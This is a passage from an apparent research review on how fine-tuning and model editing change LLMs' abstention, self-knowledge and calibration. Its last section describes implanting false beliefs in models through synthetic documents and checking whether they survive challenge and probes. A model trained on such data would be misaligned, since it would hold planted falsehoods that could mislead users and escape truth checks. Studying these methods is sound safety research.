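Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affected the model's behaviour by altering them while the chat version of the model was answering. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, where it had previously refused only some. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly but could make the model invent details about a player who did not exist.

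These alterations were about twice as large as the model's normal activations in those layers, so they show what the features can do under strong intervention. In a second, less artificial test, the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could produce the unknown-entity signal, and refusals fell sharply. Ordinary refusals therefore seem to depend on that signal, at least in this model. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

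Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, before chat training taught it to refuse. They suggest that chat training connected refusal to an existing recognition signal. They also found that strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the parts of the attention mechanism that retrieve facts give less weight to the name.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that leads the model to say it lacks information is on by default, unless a "known entity" feature suppresses it. That feature activates for the basketball player Michael Jordan but not for the unknown name "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen naturally when a model recognises a name but knows nothing else about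 the person.

These findings suggest two ways fine-tuning could stop a model from abstaining. Training on Wnzatj SAS rewards the model for answering a question it would previously have declined. The model could adapt by weakening the link between "I don't recognise this" and refusal, so that the recognition signal survives but the model no longer expresses it. Or it could start treating unfamiliar names in general as familiar, and so lose the self-knowledge itself.

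*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. It found that models trained on biographies of thousands of made-up people were overconfident about people missing from the training data. It suggests that the internal representations of names crowd together as a model learns more of them, which makes an unseen name harder to distinguish from a learned one, though this is a conjecture based on a simplified picture of the model's memory.

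### What changes inside the fine-tuned model

Shen and colleagues looked for a change in recognition by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. They projected the final-layer activation at the last token of each question onto the main directions of variation among questions about non-existent things. In the original Llama, well-known facts formed one group, and the invented contracts and authors lay apart from it. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, both the contracts and the invented authors were indistinguishable from well-known facts. This made sense for the contracts, which the model had now been trained on, but not for the invented authors, which were absent from the training data. LoRA reduced the separation similarly.

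It is hard to test for self-knowledge at the final layer, because the model computes its next word directly from it. If the model is about to output a name instead of "I apologize", the final-layer activation will resemble the activation for a question it can answer, whether or not an earlier layer still represents the subject as unfamiliar. The overlap may therefore reflect the same change as the replies.

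Shen and colleagues also derive a limit on how much abstention can change:

|EA(θ) − EA(θ₀)| ≤ L × ‖W‖ × average of ‖h_θ(Q) − h_θ₀(Q)‖

Here θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and EA is the model's average tendency to abstain on questions it should decline. For each such question Q, h is the final activation, and the matrix W turns h into scores for the next token. ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, and L limits how quickly the tendency to abstain can change as the scores change.

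It follows that a large fall in abstention requires a large movement in the activations. A large movement needn't reduce abstention, though, because the activations could move in directions unrelated to it. The same inequality would apply to politeness or any other behaviour that depends smoothly on the output scores. It also uses the same W for both models, although full fine-tuning can change that matrix. Shen and colleagues call the bound "intentionally modest". It gives a reason to limit movement in the activations, but doesn't identify what caused the loss of abstention.

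### Fewer weights and renamed copies

SEAT limits that movement in two ways. The first is to freeze a random 80% of the model's weights and train only the rest. With most weights fixed, the activations for unrelated questions moved less, while those for the new facts still moved enough for the model to learn them. The supporting proof compares sparse and full training at the same learning rate, but the experiments trained Llama with SEAT at twice the rate used for full fine-tuning, so the measured activations are better evidence here than the proof.

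The second part keeps the model from applying what it learns to similar names. For every training question, SEAT makes a copy with the subject's name replaced by a random one. For example, ordinary training on the contract question "What was the address of Wnzatj SAS in the contract with Jzrcws SA?" makes the correct answer, 941 Tncnje Way, more probable. A copy might be "What was the address of Bdrokv SAS in the contract with Jzrcws SA?" The original model would respond that it is sorry but has no information about such a contract. SEAT penalises the model being trained when its probabilities on the copy differ from the original model's.

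The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that, on the copy, the original model gives a 95% probability to starting an apology and 5% to starting an address. If fine-tuning has changed these to 10% and 90%, the penalty is

0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 1.99

The penalty is about 0.02 if the probabilities have only changed to 90% and 10%. SEAT adds this penalty to the usual training loss, so the model learns the address of Wnzatj SAS but still declines to answer for Bdrokv SAS.

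Unlike the self-distillation method that Kaplan and colleagues prefer, SEAT applies its penalty only to the renamed copies, not to the new facts. But it preserves whatever the original model did with unfamiliar names, so if that model already invented answers about them, the updated model would be trained to do the same.

The renamed copies and the frozen weights both contributed. On Llama trained on the contracts, abstention was 63% with full fine-tuning and renamed copies, 81% with frozen weights and no copies, and 95% with frozen weights and copies together. Choosing more carefully which weights to freeze raised the 81% to as much as 91%, but made almost no difference once the copies were included.

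One example suggests that the renamed copies help a model abstain when a question resembles its training data. The researchers asked for the delivery address in a contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, which none of the models had seen. After full fine-tuning, Llama invented an address in the style of the training answers, "953 Aupudl Street". When it was trained with most of its weights frozen but without renamed copies, it gave an address in Brussels. The SEAT version replied that it had no information about the contract. Freezing weights had preserved most abstentions about imaginary sports and creatures, but it did not prevent an invented answer about a company that resembled the ones in training.

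### Very small updates

Even tiny updates can remove refusals. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. In some runs they added one or ten known facts for each new one. They then tested the model on 21,036 questions, using ten different prompts for each. The original model refused 3,189 times, which they give as 15% of cases. After fine-tuning, it refused far less often:

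| New facts | No known facts added | One known fact per new fact | Ten known facts per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 758 | 816 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Learning a single new fact removed about three quarters of the model's refusals, and learning ten removed them all. With 500 new facts and some known ones, the model refused at most once.

The model trained on one new fact and ten known ones is the most informative case. If learning unknown facts were the only cause, adding known facts should have done no further harm, yet refusals fell from 758 to zero. The number of weight updates doesn't explain this, because the batch size was 16, so 1 example and 11 examples both fit in a single batch, and ten epochs should have meant about ten updates in each case. But the extra examples did give the model more practice in giving a short, direct answer. This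 suggests that the model lost the habit of refusing, though the learning rate was high and a gentler update might do less damage.

Some models also began to repeat the same answers. Before training, the model gave 48,136 different answers across all the questions and prompts, and its most common correct answer was "Animalia", the animal kingdom, given 661 times. After it learned ten new facts, it gave only 22,804 different answers, and the French town of Alençon came up 9,393 times in the runs with this problem. With 100 new facts, the number of different answers was back up to 49,403, but the refusals had not returned, so the repetition and the loss of refusals seem to be separate effects.

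Some of the lost refusals had been unjustified. After training on one new fact and ten known ones, the model consistently got 45 questions right that it had never got right before. The original model had refused about nine of these, so it could already produce the answers to about nine of the more than 3,000 questions it stopped refusing.

### Lost knowledge or a lost habit

The repair depends on whether the model has lost its self-knowledge or only the habit of expressing it. If the model still registers that a name is unfamiliar, a developer only has to reconnect that signal to its replies. Otherwise, training the model to say "I don't know" could make it refuse more often without making it better at choosing which questions to refuse.

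Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that self-knowledge survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, after which it became much worse at declining questions it should not answer. They trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, where the unanswerable ones rest on false premises. The probes did well at every layer of the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the original model also worked unchanged on the fine-tuned one, so the model still represented the distinction in much the same form.

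This is the most direct evidence that only the expression was lost, but it concerns a different kind of question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) sorts the situations that call for abstention into six groups and lists false premises separately from events after a model's training. A probe might recognise a false premise from the wording or from general knowledge, but neither would show whether the model had been trained on Kevin Farrell's announcement. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned on an ordinary question-answering dataset, whereas Shen and colleagues used records they knew were new to the model.

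Shi and colleagues also report that honesty recovered after only 60 steps of training on examples that included "I don't know". This is weaker evidence, since a model can quickly learn to refuse without learning when to. In their main comparison, this kind of training raised the F1 score on FalseQA from 56.5% to 68.6%, but the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. F1 can rise just because a model refuses more often. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, a model that refuses all of them scores 66.7%.

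The paper's own repair did better. It finds neurons that matter for honest refusals but not for the new task, resets them to their original values, and adjusts them to work with the rest of the fine-tuned model. Averaged over five tests, F1 rose from 52% to 73%, and the gap in refusal rates widened from 31 to 43 points. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed. The method is promising because it needed only 256 examples, but it doesn't show what was lost, since restoring old weights could bring back either a lost recognition signal or a lost habit of refusing.

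The evidence suggests that when refusals disappear suddenly and almost completely, the model has mostly lost the habit of refusing. This can happen after about ten weight adjustments, and examples of known facts can make it worse. The model may also get worse at telling whether it knows a name when that name resembles the new ones. The invented address in Brussels hints at this, and it fits the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that new facts do the most damage to facts about similarly represented names, but one example is thin evidence. Both kinds of loss could occur in the same model.

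### Measurements that could tell them apart

Replies alone aren't enough to distinguish the two losses. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, some older Claude models were worse at reporting their internal states than variants of the same models trained to avoid refusals, so a model can have an ability that doesn't appear in its normal replies. Asking a model directly whether it knows something is also unreliable. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma "Are you sure you know" an entity, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and altering the recognition features changed this only slightly.

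A better test would check whether the unknown-entity features still activate for unfamiliar names after fine-tuning, and whether strengthening them still produces refusals.

| Signal still appears for unfamiliar names | Strengthening it still produces refusals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model still recognises unfamiliar names, but the link to refusal is broken |
| No | Yes | The model no longer recognises unfamiliar names |
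| No | No | Both are damaged |
| Yes | Yes | The signal survives but is too weak to overcome the new habit of answering |

A large enough push might make almost any model refuse, so the researchers would need to compare how large the push must be before and after fine-tuning. The unfamiliar names should also look ordinary, so that the model can't identify them from odd spelling or words such as "imaginary".

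Measuring the probabilities of the invented answers would also help. If the model gives "Ringo Starr" a much lower probability than answers it knows, its confidence still distinguishes the two, and software could withhold the doubtful answers even though the model no longer abstains. Pletenev and colleagues describe their fine-tuned models as more confident, but they base this on the fall in refusals and did not measure confidence directly. Among questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had not refused, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. A model can therefore contain some information about likely errors even when it answers.

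Another approach is to change the format of the question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) takes multiple-choice questions that a model answered with "Unknown" and asks them again without that option, which can reveal whether the model had an answer. Researchers could do the opposite with a fine-tuned model, adding an "Unknown" option to questions it now answers with made-up facts. If the model chose "Unknown" mainly for facts it lacked, it would still have self-knowledge that its ordinary replies no longer show.

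Finally, researchers need to test whether new facts are necessary for the loss. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Pletenev and colleagues report abstention for a model trained only on known facts, though Kaplan and colleagues made that comparison for accuracy. If such a model also stopped abstaining, practice at giving short, direct answers would be enough to cause the loss, and filtering unknown facts out of the training data would not prevent it.

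## Overconfidence from training on what the model already knows

Filtering unknown facts out of the training data protects a model's accuracy, but training only on facts it already gets right can make it overconfident. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found that calibration got worse as the share of known examples rose.

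They graded the questions by Gekhman and colleagues' method but kept only the two extremes, highly known and unknown. From these they built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown (a ratio of 5:0) to all known (0:5). Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the share of known questions on OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and MathQA. Replacing one unknown example in five with a known one was enough to increase it. Accuracy followed no regular pattern. The calibration result held for three other models, for full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, and for medical exam questions that they had converted to open-ended questions.

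### Confidence that rises after accuracy stops

When the model trained on known examples, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 weight updates, while its confidence kept rising. On unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together, so the gap between them stayed small.

The usual training loss helps explain this. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If p is already 0.80, the model picks the right option and the loss is 0.22. Raising p to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01 without changing the answer, so training keeps raising p. A second explanation, which is an inference, is that a training set of known examples contains almost no questions the model gets wrong. Near-certainty is justified on that set, but not on a test set that includes such questions. Wang and colleagues offer a looser explanation, that known examples fit what the model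 has already learned, while unknown ones force it to change how it chooses between answers.

Training on known examples also left the model's confidence less useful for finding errors than training on unknown ones did. In a test outside the training domain at step 600, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 85% of random pairs after training on unknown examples (an AUROC of 0.85), and in 77% after training on known ones. The model trained on known examples had an average confidence above 85% on both right and wrong answers, which leaves little room to separate them. Both AUROC figures come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether training on unknown examples improved on the original model or only harmed it less.

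Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They trained the base version of Llama-3-8B to answer competition problems directly, without writing out the steps. Over four epochs, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, and its confidence in its top answer kept growing. But the share of problems for which at least one of 256 sampled answers was right fell from 65.2% to 44.5%, because the model kept repeating the same wrong answers. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest problems was already making repeated sampling less successful. This supports the link between easy examples and overconfidence, though the difficulty levels came from the dataset rather than from a test of what the model knew.

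Fine-tuning can improve or worsen how well confidence ranks answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence measures before and after fine-tuning, using six models and three tasks. Ranking got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. This split is hard to interpret because the changes for token probability and token entropy are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, such as +0.209 and −0.208 for one model on translation. One would expect this if entropy, which measures doubt, had been scored as confidence. But even for token probability alone, the change was in one direction for all six models on question answering and in the opposite direction for four of them on mathematics. A developer can't assume that the OpenBookQA result will hold for a different task.

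### Penalising confidence only on known examples

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, slows the rise in confidence on known examples and leaves the training on new ones unchanged. Grading each example from 170 answers would be too slow during training, so CogCalib uses the loss as a quick test. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. CogCalib treats an example as known if its loss is at or below a cut-off.

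The cut-off has to change as the model learns. At intervals, such as once an epoch, the model answers a fixed sample of 80 to 1,000 training questions. CogCalib records whether each answer is right and the model's loss on the correct answer, then picks the cut-off that best separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. "Known" therefore means that the model can currently answer the question, even if it learned the fact during this training. Before the first cut-off is set, the model trains briefly on the task to learn the answer format, since a high loss could otherwise reflect unfamiliar wording.

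The loss on each example is then

L = L_CE + I × α × L_cal

L_CE is the usual loss, I is 1 for a known example and 0 for an unknown one, L_cal is a penalty on high confidence, and α sets the strength of that penalty. The researchers tried three penalties. The simplest, label smoothing, sets a target of about 90% for the right answer instead of 100% and spreads the rest over the alternatives.

The loss identified known examples with about 99% accuracy in multiple-choice tasks and 84% in open ones. The multiple-choice figure is high partly because any option with more than half the probability is automatically the model's first choice.

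Averaged over its tasks, CogCalib cut Llama3-8B's ECE by 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These are the multiple-choice results with label smoothing:

| Task | ECE: ordinary fine-tuning | ECE: temperature adjusted afterwards | ECE: CogCalib | Accuracy: ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy: CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 | 81.4% | 81.6% |
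| WinoGrande, small | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| BoolQ | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 | 90.1% | 90.2% |

Adjusting the temperature helped much less and could worsen calibration on other kinds of question. For a model fine-tuned on open questions from HotpotQA, the temperature fitted to those questions raised ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.159 to 0.379. CogCalib with label smoothing lowered that ECE to 0.042.

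Accuracy fell when the researchers applied the penalty to every example or to a random selection, rather than only to known examples. Results with one of the three penalties, which rewards spread-out probabilities, also depended heavily on its strength. On the small WinoGrande set, ECE was 0.024 at a strength of 0.1 but 0.187 at 0.075, which is worse than adjusting the temperature. The evaluation of CogCalib covers ECE and accuracy but not AUROC, so the method may have lowered confidence without making right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

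Deleting known examples would be simpler, but it didn't work reliably. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge and worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences between the datasets. The deletion experiment is not directly comparable to their experiment with six mixtures, because deletion shrinks the training set and the mixtures were all the same size. Deletion also carries another risk, since Dang and colleagues found that unknown facts did far more damage when no known facts of the same type remained.

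*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured the confidence a model states in words, which none of the above covers. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so higher is worse. In one case, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 14.7 points, while a method that adapts the learning rate to the loss raised it by 9.1. Using the loss to control training seems to help here too, but most of the damage remained.

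### Why new facts seem both to harm and to help

Gekhman and colleagues found that learning new facts made a model less accurate, while Wang and colleagues found that training on them gave better calibration. Both can be true, because a less accurate model can be better calibrated. For example, a model that gets 70% of questions right with an average confidence of 0.72 knows less than one that gets 80% right with an average confidence of 0.95, but its confidence is closer to its accuracy. Wang and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile with the lost abstentions described in the previous section, because a model with sensible confidence ought to recognise what it doesn't know. Several differences between the experiments could explain this conflict.

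Partial tests show that the kind of question can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found the same calibration pattern with open medical questions. Conversely, *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) found that models did worse after training on correct facts that conflicted with their own knowledge, and Gekhman and colleagues note that this work used multiple-choice questions and short training runs. The format may still change what "unknown" means. A model guessing at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 160 samples, so a model that is never right must consistently prefer a wrong option. Training on such questions corrects confident errors, whereas an unknown open question may be one for which the model has no answer. Nobody has tested whether that difference matters.

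Wang and colleagues measured output probabilities, while Shen and colleagues and Pletenev and colleagues counted abstentions. Low confidence and invented answers can occur together. If a model makes up names, giving each a probability of 3%, and 3% of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated and never abstains. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that even under ideal conditions a calibrated model can be expected to produce some false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so low confidence need not lead to "I don't know".

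The best evidence for a link between the two findings comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model struggles to learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what such answers tend to be. The best guess that ignores the question is

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, answer), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

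In ordinary fine-tuning, this is how often each answer occurs. Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama2-7B. When the correct answers in training were spread evenly across the four letters, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions approached 25% each. When the unfamiliar training examples had only B or C as answers, the probabilities of those two letters approached 50% each. On open trivia questions, a model trained on the true answers increasingly made up answers to unfamiliar questions, while one trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that answer in the test.

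The same habit of guessing could therefore look good in one experiment and bad in another. If a model doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, assigning 25% to each of four letters is sensible confidence, but guessing at an open question produces an invented name. A model trained only on examples it already knows would have no chance to learn this cautious guessing, which might add to its overconfidence. Kang and colleagues tested the guessing itself, but it is only an inference that guessing reconciles the other experiments, since neither the calibration experiment nor the abstention experiments measured both confidence and abstention.

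The studies also used different **test questions**. Wang and colleagues calculated ECE over whole test sets, which mix questions the model could and couldn't answer before. Gekhman and colleagues found the damage in facts the model had known, and Shen and colleagues asked about things that don't exist, such as imaginary sports. Average calibration could improve even as a model loses known facts or invents answers about things that don't exist. This too is untested, because Wang and colleagues don't break down their calibration results by how well the model originally knew each fact.

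The experiments also differ in length of training. At the listed batch size of two, 600 steps show the model about 1,200 examples, counting repeats, while fifty passes through Gekhman and colleagues' data show it more than 300,000. Length matters for accuracy, since Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did almost no harm when training stopped early. Long training can't explain the loss of abstention, though, because Pletenev and colleagues saw it after about ten weight updates. It is an open question whether the calibration advantage of unknown examples survives long training. It may not, because under the loss function, once a model has learned a new fact, further training raises its confidence just as it does for an old one.

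Wang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds are significantly worse calibrated than base models. Some of the apparent benefit of unknown examples may therefore come from reducing overconfidence the models already had. Gekhman and colleagues used a base model, which had less overconfidence to correct. This explanation is also an inference.

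### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking about the same facts in open questions and in four-option multiple-choice questions. They would fine-tune a base model and its instruction-tuned version on equally large sets of known, mixed and unknown facts, saving copies from the first few steps until the model had memorised every answer. Each copy would answer questions about facts the original model knew, real facts it didn't know, and invented subjects. The researchers would record whether each reply was right, its output probability, and whether the model abstained.

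| If the main cause is | Then one would expect |
|---|---|
| The kind of question | Unknown examples give better calibration with four options, but not when the same facts appear in open questions |
| What is measured | In the same model, confidence in invented answers stays low while abstention disappears |
| The test questions | ECE improves over all questions together, while accuracy on known facts falls |
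| The length of training | The calibration advantage shrinks as the model memorises the unknown facts |
| The starting model | The advantage is larger for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The difference in measurement is the easiest to check, because researchers could use models that have already stopped abstaining instead of training new ones.

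## Confidence in facts that have been edited

Model editing changes one chosen fact, so researchers can compare a model's confidence in that fact before and after the change. To judge whether the new confidence is accurate, they also need to know how confident the model ought to be. Most test edits make this difficult because they insert false claims. For example, Hasegawa and colleagues edited a model to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria instead of the United States. A model that then answers "Syria" with 95% confidence has learned the edit but is badly wrong about DiCaprio.

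### What the right confidence would be

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as a form of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should respond to new information. On the Bayesian view, which the paper adopts, confidence in a claim after an update should depend on the earlier confidence and the strength of the evidence. But in a typical edit, the editing method receives only a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and the target "London", with no source or reason to believe the claim. It would make sense for a model to accept such a claim from its developer and doubt it from a stranger, but the editing tests don't distinguish the two.

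They also object to testing with false edits, because earlier work found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a model's mistake. They suggest using events from after the model's training data ended, because the new answers are true and the model can't already know them. Even then, it may be unclear what else should change. For example, if the UK prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, nobody could say how probable each alternative address should be.

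Most editing methods adjust only the probability of the answer, so the model's stated confidence may not change to match.

To get an exact standard, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on sentences covering 100,000 facts, adapted from Wikidata so that some facts made others more likely. Where a person studied, for example, affected their probable occupation. A separate Bayesian model counted the same sentences and calculated how probable each answer should be:

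P(answer) = (1 + sentences giving that answer) ÷ (number of possible answers + all sentences on the question)

Suppose there are ten possible schools and 40 sentences that all name the same one. Any other school then has a probability of 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. One new sentence naming a different school raises that school's probability to only about 4%, and it takes 930 such sentences to reach 95%. The researchers therefore weighted each edit as either 1,000 sentences or the smallest number needed to bring the new answer to 95%. The Bayesian model also revised the person's probable occupation to match the new school.

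The researchers then edited the language model with LoRA. It gave the new answer every time, and the average error in its probabilities for the edited facts, compared with the Bayesian model, fell from 0.23 to 0.05. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the language model was right only 1% of the time, and its average error rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one case, editing the school a woman attended should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since theirs could memorise facts but lacked some basic logical skills.

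### Accuracy rises more than confidence

Hasegawa and colleagues used a simpler standard, which was whether the model's answer agreed with the edit. They tested three methods on five base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and on the chat version of each, which they treat as trained on human preferences. ROME rewrites one layer of the model. MEND uses a small helper network to turn an ordinary training step into a more targeted change to the weights. IKE leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt.

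The test facts came from two datasets, 837 from WikiData-counterfact and 1,301 from ZsRE. The researchers asked about each fact in the wording used for the edit and in a reworded form, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship is known as". The right answer to this example was "United States of America" before the edit and "Syria" afterwards. A model can answer correctly in the original wording by memorising a string of words, but it needs some grasp of the meaning to answer the reworded form. Confidence was the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

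The table averages their results for the reworded WikiData-counterfact questions. The gap is confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a negative number means underconfidence. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the values calculated from the other columns because of rounding.

| | Base models: accuracy | Base models: confidence | Base models: gap | Chat models: accuracy | Chat models: confidence | Chat models: gap |
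|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 14.7% | 12.2% | −2.5 | 15.8% | 22.0% | +6.2 |
| ROME | 58.8% | 47.5% | −11.4 | 54.5% | 49.2% | −5.4 |
| MEND | 28.0% | 31.0% | +3.0 | 21.9% | 34.1% | +12.3 |
| IKE | 83.8% | 71.7% | −12.1 | 79.2% | 71.1% | −8.0 |

In the base models, ROME raised accuracy by 44 points but confidence by only 35. ROME moved all ten models towards underconfidence, and IKE moved nine. MEND, which often failed to make the edit, moved eight models towards overconfidence. Hasegawa and colleagues conclude that successful editing leads to underconfidence.

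The chat models were overconfident on average before editing, so the same kind of shift brought their confidence closer to the right level. ROME raised the average ECE of the base models from 0.070 to 0.120, but the chat models stayed at about 0.08. Developers can't count on the shift to partly cancel overconfidence in this way, because after ROME one chat model was still 3 points overconfident and another was 13 points underconfident.

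When questions used the same wording as the edit, Llama3-8B edited with ROME gave the new answer 98.6% of the time, with an average confidence of about 94%. When the questions were reworded, accuracy fell to 69% and confidence to about 55%. A developer who tested only the original wording would find a small calibration error and miss both the larger one and the drop in accuracy.

### Why edited models might be underconfident

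Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the cause is the goal of editing. A method succeeds once the new answer is sufficiently more probable than every alternative, and it does not need to raise the probability further. They did not test this, and they say a proper explanation would need a more mathematical analysis.

The paper's results fit the early-stopping explanation poorly. ROME raised confidence in the new answer to 94% on the original wording, far more than it needed to become the model's top answer. IKE also produced underconfidence, although it has no optimisation that could stop early. A more likely explanation, though also untested, is that the edit carries over only partly to new wordings. Suppose the model is asked a reworded question and gives 55% of the probability to "Syria", the edited answer, and 30% to "United States". Its top answer agrees with the edit, but its confidence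 is only 55%. If this happened on every question, the model would be 100% accurate and 45 points underconfident.

Some of the shift towards underconfidence may also come from the rise in accuracy, without any flaw in the editing method. A model can be at most 10 points underconfident when it is right 10% of the time, and at most 10 points overconfident when it is right 90% of the time. On the reworded ZsRE questions, no model scored above 11% before editing, and five scored above 85% after ROME. A fairer test would compare edited facts with unedited facts that the model gets right equally often.

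The scores before editing are also doubtful. Both Qwen models got 0% on both datasets in both wordings. It is hard to believe they knew none of these facts, so some correct answers were probably marked wrong because they were in an unexpected format. This would make the models look more overconfident before editing than they were, and exaggerate the shift. The IKE results for the two Llama3.2-3B models on reworded WikiData-counterfact questions are also identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.

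"Underconfident" applies only if the edit counts as correct. Llama3-8B is about 4.5 points underconfident on the original wording if "Syria" is the right answer. Measured against the real world, it would be right at most 1.4% of the time, and so at least 92 points overconfident. The first figure matters to a developer whose edits are true, because a help system that answers customers only above a certain confidence would pass correct answers about the newly edited facts to human staff. Hasegawa and colleagues give this example, but their test facts were false, so they have not shown that true updates have the same effect.

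They also measured calibration but not discrimination, so their results don't show whether confidence was higher when an edit had worked than when it had failed. If it was, a developer could correct the underconfidence by rescaling the confidence scores.

### Whether the model holds the fact like a real one

A model could agree with an edit, even confidently, just by repeating a phrase it has learned. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether models treat implanted facts like those they learned in original training. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some described plausible recent events, while others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three ways of implanting the claims: training on synthetic documents, a persuasive prompt, and AlphaEdit, a newer locate-and-edit method.

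The first test was whether a model used the implanted claim in related tasks. A model that accepts that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and allow for extra wear on the ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents usually did this, except with the most absurd claims. Prompted models usually did too, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

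In 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%, then told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer with what it actually believed. In their published examples, the model trained on documents still replied that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model gave the real result.

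Most claims implanted with documents also survived four rounds of debate with another model. The reasoning model Qwen3-32B, after training on such documents, was no more likely to reject the claims when it reasoned for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The absurd claims held up less well. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

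Finally, the researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements. These probes usually classified the implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from documents or from a prompt. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 topics, tested them on one they had left out, and repeated this for each topic. The probes identified most of the false claims as false, but they missed every document-implanted event dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated shortly before it.

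The probes' success on the other claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe might have picked up traces of that style.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed to replace one short answer with another. Each claim in this experiment was a story several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to break into single sentences. AlphaEdit identifies a subject by the activation at the last token of its name, but that activation also reflects everything earlier in the sentence, so long sentences make the edit less precise. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help. It might do better on a simple fact such as DiCaprio's citizenship, although Hase and colleagues found that even simple edits failed to change related facts.

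Training on documents also uses far more data. The 40,000 documents for each claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. The model usually began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### Strength of belief and strength of evidence

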